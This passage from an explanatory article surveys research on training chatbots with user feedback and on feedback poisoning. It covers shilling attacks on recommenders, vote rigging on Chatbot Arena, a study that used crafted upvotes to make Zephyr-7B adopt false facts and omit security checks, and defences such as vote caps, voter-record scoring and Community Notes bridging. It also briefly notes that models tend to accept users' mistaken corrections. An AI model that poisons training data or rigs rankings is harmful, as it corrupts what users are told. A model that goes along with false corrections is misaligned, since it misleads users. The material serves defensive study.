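| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to criticised prompts, criticism hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to criticised prompts, criticism shown | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing the criticism gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones. In all four combinations of model and data set, showing the criticism did worse on WildBench than imitating the stronger model on random prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes may teach it to follow instructions less closely.

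Some of the noise may come from the language model the researchers used to find the feedback. In fully annotated conversations, its labels matched human labels for only 55% of messages when it sorted them into praise, criticism and neither.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that models learn little from such feedback. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and planted small, known faults in them, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing condition in a database command, so that they could check whether a revision removed each fault. They asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's correction. The larger model fixed 86% of the faults without the correction and 96% with it. On 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, the rate rose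 from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

Yet when a strong language model compared the larger model's two revisions of each answer with a planted fault, it preferred the one written without feedback in 38% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27%, and called the rest ties. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time, and 34% of the time in the corresponding cases from real conversations. It called some of the remaining cases ties rather than choosing the faulty revision. Feedback led to more changes of substance, but the judge tended to reward changes of style.

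Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models fail to recognise the same faults they fail to fix. To test this, they had the larger model judge the smaller one's revisions. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, and 72% of the time when it needed feedback. If they are right, feedback is most useful where automatic judges are least able to detect the benefit.

This accounts for some of the earlier results but probably not all of them. In one of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, answers written with the criticism beat answers written without it only 19% of the time when the judge couldn't see the criticism, and 48% of the time when it could. The missing criticism could explain the first figure, but it doesn't explain the second as easily, because the judge then had the criticism and still didn't favor the answers written with it. That judge was, however,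 a much weaker model than the one in the later study.

The two studies also tested different uses of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a model feedback on the answer it was revising, without any retraining, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether feedback on old answers improves new ones. A correction that helps in one conversation can be misleading in others. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a model that learns from this might offer vegan recipes to everyone. Researchers in the later study filtered out such personal feedback, about half of the total, but the earlier training data presumably contained a good deal of it.

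The results from real conversations are also less reliable than those with planted faults. An automatic judge counted a revision as a success if it did what the user had asked, so following a mistaken correction would also count as a success. When human annotators checked these verdicts, their agreement with the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real conversations. There is therefore good evidence that accurate corrections help a model repair an answer, but whether training on ordinary users' corrections makes a chatbot better is still in dispute.

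### Why a correction carries more than a vote

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much the content of feedback matters, by giving the two models progressively less information about each planted fault.

| What the model was told | Faults fixed, larger model | Faults fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
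| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down conveys only that an answer is wrong. Feedback of that kind improved each model about a third as much as a full correction did. The same model that had inserted the faults wrote the simulated corrections, so they were more precise than most users' corrections would be.

Information theory helps explain the difference. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If only 0.1% of messages get a heart, learning whether a message got one provides about 0.01 bits on average. Suppose an answer has sixteen steps, one of which is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. A user who points to the wrong step provides four bits, and one who also corrects it provides more. A thumbs-down doesn't show which step is wrong, so a reward model can locate the error only by comparing many votes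 on answers that share some of the steps.

Votes in long conversations are even vaguer. Han and colleagues note that a reaction may be about the latest reply, an earlier one or something the user said, and the classifier must identify which. A written correction usually makes clear what it refers to.

The extra information in a correction helps only if the user is right. A mistaken correction gives the model a specific falsehood to repeat, and a model that already tends to agree with its users will often accept it. A mistaken thumbs-down does less harm because it only slightly lowers the score of a good answer, and other people's votes can outweigh it.

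## Votes cast to manipulate the system, 2004 to 2026

The failures described so far can happen even if every user votes sincerely. But some people give false feedback on purpose to change what a system recommends, ranks or learns. Researchers call this feedback poisoning, and it was a problem for online shops and film sites long before companies trained chatbots on votes.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

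A shill is someone who poses as an ordinary customer to promote a product. Lam and Riedl applied the word to fake accounts in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004). In a shilling attack, someone creates fake user profiles and uses them to rate items, either to raise an item in the recommendations or to lower it. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (Chichani, Golwala and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms "push" and "nuke" for these two aims.

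The attack works because collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from those of similar people. Suppose a site averages the ratings of the 20 users most similar to a customer, all of whom gave a film two stars. If ten fake profiles displace half of these users and give the film five stars, the prediction rises to 3.5. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) explains that the system has to judge the fake profiles similar to real users, so each one needs a plausible history. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the "average attack", in which each fake profile also gives a set of other items their average ratings, so that it resembles many real users at once.

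Real people have odd tastes, so a profile that follows the averages too closely looks suspicious. The detection methods cited in *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) date back to 2005 and include searches for abnormal profiles and for items with abnormal ratings during some period. Attackers can respond by training a model to generate more convincing profiles. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) extended this approach to recommenders that use information besides ratings. They report that their profiles were effective and hard to detect.

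Sony, Amazon and eBay have reported shilling attacks, according to *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022). But *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (2018) points out that research had relied on simulated attacks and offered little evidence of what fake ratings do in practice. Most research on chatbots has the same limitation.

### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

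Chatbot Arena ranks models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to its visitors' comparisons, and hides the models' names until after the vote. A high rank is good publicity, so a company could gain from false votes for its own model.

A voter who wants to manipulate a leaderboard first has to recognise which model wrote a response. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that simple classifiers based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes.

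| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because the target model appears in only about one pair in 65. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer genuine votes.

Votes on pairs that don't include the target model can also help the attacker. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote against a rival lowers the rival's score, and a vote for a model that the target has often beaten raises the target's. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 extra votes, slightly more than 1% of the total. Models rose about four places on average when the attacker manipulated only pairs that included the target,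 and about ten when it manipulated every pair. They also say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a rank. They count every pair the attacker sees as a vote, so their figures are comparable with the last column of the table, not the middle one.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, showed that an attacker can change a leaderboard's ranking without casting false votes. To a data set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, they added honest votes on prompts in the language that suited the target model best. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd place to 18th.

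A developer can also enter additional models. In the Borda count example, the presence of C put B ahead of A, so B's developer could have entered C to get that result. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised some targets by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Combining the copies with selected prompts moved one model up 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten places.

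The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. In this data set, a rise of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Chatbot Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same share would be up to about 100,000.

Before these studies, Chatbot Arena blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. In early 2025 its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

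### Teaching a chatbot a false fact

A leaderboard attack changes a chatbot's reputation, but false votes can also change the chatbot itself if a company trains on them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a chatbot this way using only prompts and votes.

Such a user can't write the training examples, because the chatbot writes its own answers. The attacker therefore words requests so that the chatbot sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. The attacker hopes the next round of training will teach the model to repeat the falsehood even when people ask about the subject normally.

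The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public data set of ordinary feedback. In a multiple-choice test about an invented animal, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly, it chose the false description 97% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

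The test offered two options, so guessing would produce the false answer half the time. The 51% result therefore shows that the model lost a correct belief without adopting the false one, while 65% indicates a mild preference for the false answer.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With data sets of up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and false financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, since only 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts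 what it knows.

The effects were also smaller under DPO, at 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 51% to 65%. They checked their results on a second model of about the same size, but didn't test a deployed service, which might filter its feedback. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but not that it would work on a commercial chatbot.

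### Why honest votes don't cancel the false ones

In the test with false financial news, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share. This suggests that a few hundred false votes could have an effect even among millions of honest ones. The untrained model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time.

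Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in unrelated directions. As an idealised example, suppose each vote moves the model by one unit and the model can move in 10,000 independent directions. The 200 false votes add up to 200 units in one direction. If 1,800 honest votes point in random directions, their combined effect along that direction is typically about √(1,800/10,000), or 0.4 units. With 100,000 honest votes, it is only about three units.

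Honest votes can cancel false ones only if they concern the same subject, and a vote on a pasta recipe contains no information about an invented animal. If 600 people voted against a false claim that had received 200 false upvotes, a vote classifier would learn an approval rate of 25% for that claim. But only the attacker asks about an animal that doesn't exist. The same reasoning suggests that small firms, new products and little-known people are easier targets than famous ones. The experiments didn't test this, because their honest feedback was general even when the false claims concerned well-known companies and institutions.

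Most of these models went through the data once, so adding honest examples made training longer without reducing the number of poisoned examples each model trained on. If a company instead trained for a fixed number of steps on a random sample of its votes, a larger pool of honest votes would leave fewer poisoned ones in the sample, and the poisoned share of the pool would matter again.

### Limiting what one account can do

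The simplest defence is to cap the number of votes that count from each account. Suppose one account casts 200 upvotes for a false claim and 50 honest users each vote against it once. Approval is 80% if every vote counts, but 2% if the cap is one vote per account. The attacker would then need 200 accounts to get back to 80%.

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of recognising the model

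Without any defences, the total cost of attacking Chatbot Arena was about \$440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Capping votes per account increases the number of accounts an attacker needs, and requiring logins makes each account more expensive. Huang and colleagues mention the median user's activity as a possible cap, but up to half of honest users would reach it. Honest users may also behave differently once they have to log in.

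Another defence is to ignore or discount votes on prompts that someone has already used, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt. The researchers estimate this would cost about \$2.20 per prompt, or \$99,000 for the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first. The defence wouldn't stop developers who can recognise their own models in other ways, such as by a hidden watermark in the text, and it would also discard honest users' votes on common questions.

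### Judging votes by the voter's record

A person who votes falsely usually does so more than once. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether this repetition helps to find trolls, users who deliberately give bad feedback. They trained a classifier on 200 examples, about ten from each user, to recognise unsafe messages. In the tests that included trolls, they made up half the users.

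To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts and trained a model on all but one. They compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part, then repeated this for each part. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, all the labels from users who disagreed too often, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate. The trolls in the third column gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and those in the last column submitted only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

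| Method | No trolls | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who mark subtle unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls, but made the classifier one percentage point worse when there were none. Against the trolls in the last column, all of these filters made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind to teach the model that the trolls' labels were wrong. Poisoned votes about an invented animal pose the same problem, because the attacker supplies all the feedback on that animal.

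A company could instead compare each vote with its chatbot's existing answers. Before training, Zephyr rejected the invented animal 95% of the time, so votes in the animal's favour would have stood out. But the same check would throw out honest corrections of the chatbot's mistakes, which are some of the most useful feedback the company gets.

A gentler option is to score each vote partly by the voter's other votes:

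score = α · plausibility of this vote + (1 − α) · average plausibility of the voter's other votes

With α = 0.5, a vote with a plausibility of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the voter's other votes average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. Ju and colleagues dropped votes below a threshold, though one could also use the score as a weight. On messages from real users of BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, considering a user's other messages identified bad messages better than judging each one separately. However, new users have no record, and people with unusual but sincere opinions get low scores because they often disagree with the majority. Attackers can also build a good record before they cast manipulative votes.

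On Chatbot Arena, attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include their target model were easy to detect, but those who followed the public ranking on these pairs looked like normal users. Huang and colleagues found that a site could catch the second group by publishing slightly false scores and watching for users whose votes matched the errors, though this makes the leaderboard less accurate.

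### Filtering surprising votes and unusual prompts

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradict past results. The strictest version of their filter dropped a win by the weaker model if the stronger one was expected to win more than 70% of the time. The most effective attacks still moved a model up six or seven places. Such a filter can also seriously distort an honest ranking. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every new win by the weaker model, so the stronger one appears to win every time. The filter would also hide most of the evidence if the weaker model improved.

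The attack on Zephyr relied on oddly worded requests, so a filter on prompts is a more natural defence against it. A company could hold back feedback on unusual prompts until someone had reviewed it. Suppose that 200 of a million votes are poisoned, and a filter holds back 95% of these but also 2% of the honest votes. Reviewers would have to find 190 poisoned votes among about 20,000 honest ones. If the company instead discarded everything the filter caught, it would lose feedback on rare languages and specialised questions, where it may already have little. The filter would also miss an attacker who used more ordinary prompts to elicit the false answer.

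Robust aggregation keeps every vote but changes how the votes are combined, so that a small group has less influence on the result. To protect leaderboards from copied models, Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. In the full version of this rule, a win by the model in tenth place counts a tenth as much as a win by the leader. They preferred to mix this rule with the ordinary formula, because the full version changed the ranking too much even without an attack. With reweighting, the largest gain from copied models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The method therefore limits extreme cases but does not reduce manipulation in general.

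### Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, counts agreement between people who usually disagree instead of the total number of votes. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) · f(note)

The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and i(rater) is how generously the rater tends to rate. The two f terms are positions on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is high when the rater and the note are on the same side. The term i(note) measures support for the note that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. X publishes a note if i(note) reaches 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i(note) is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*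 (2026).

As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm learns viewpoints from the votes alone, so X doesn't have to ask users about their politics. It fits all the values together by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty weight is higher for the i terms (0.15) than for the f terms (0.03), so the algorithm attributes support to viewpoint where it can.

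Suppose the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that μ and the rater's own term always add up to 0.3. Each of two notes has 100 ratings:

| Note | Ratings from camp +1 | Ratings from camp −1 | Share "helpful" | i(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90, all helpful | 10, none helpful | 90% | 0.17 |
| Bridging | 50, 40 of them helpful | 50, 40 of them helpful | 80% | 0.43 |

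The partisan note has more support, but only the bridging note reaches the threshold. The partisan note would still fall short if camp +1 gave it another thousand helpful ratings, so a group can't get a note published just by casting many votes from one side.

This protection also hides true notes that only one side accepts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 contributors had rated notes helpful in 60% of cases, but only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had helpful status, and 88% were still waiting for enough agreement. The algorithm also places viewpoints on a single dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the algorithm can mistake agreement within one group for broad support if the group's members differ on that dimension but share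 an interest it doesn't capture.

### Faking agreement between opponents

*Gaming Consensus*, written by four researchers who work on Community Notes at X and colleagues at Stanford, tests how coordinated accounts could fake the agreement across viewpoints that Community Notes looks for. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so the accounts can first vote like people with different views, then all support the same note. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up with viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4, covering most of the range of real users.

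The researchers then looked at notes that had at least ten ratings and a below-median score. Up to 10.7% of these could reach the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. Manipulating a note would take more work than adding those ratings, because each account also needs a convincing history. At 100 ratings per account, nine accounts would need 900 ratings before they began manipulating the note.

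They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For a single note, the formula is a straight line that relates ratings to viewpoints, and i(note) is the line's height where the viewpoint is zero. If most raters are on one side of zero, a low rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the line and raise its height at zero. The algorithm then predicts that people with other views would like the note more.

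These results apply only to the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together, and waits for more ratings before it confirms a note's status. It has since added defences against the attack. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes another protection, a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. As with other checks based on a voter's record, accounts can pass this filter by voting normally until they need to cheat. The study also found weaknesses by simulating raters who followed the algorithm's own assumptions, so its findings may not apply exactly to real contributors.

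X publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. This lets outsiders check the algorithm's decisions and find weaknesses, but it can also help attackers plan.

A company would have trouble applying this design to chatbot votes. Community Notes averaged about 69 ratings per note, whereas usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer. The company would have to group similar answers before it could tell whether people with different views approved of them, and a false claim about an obscure subject might still have no honest raters.
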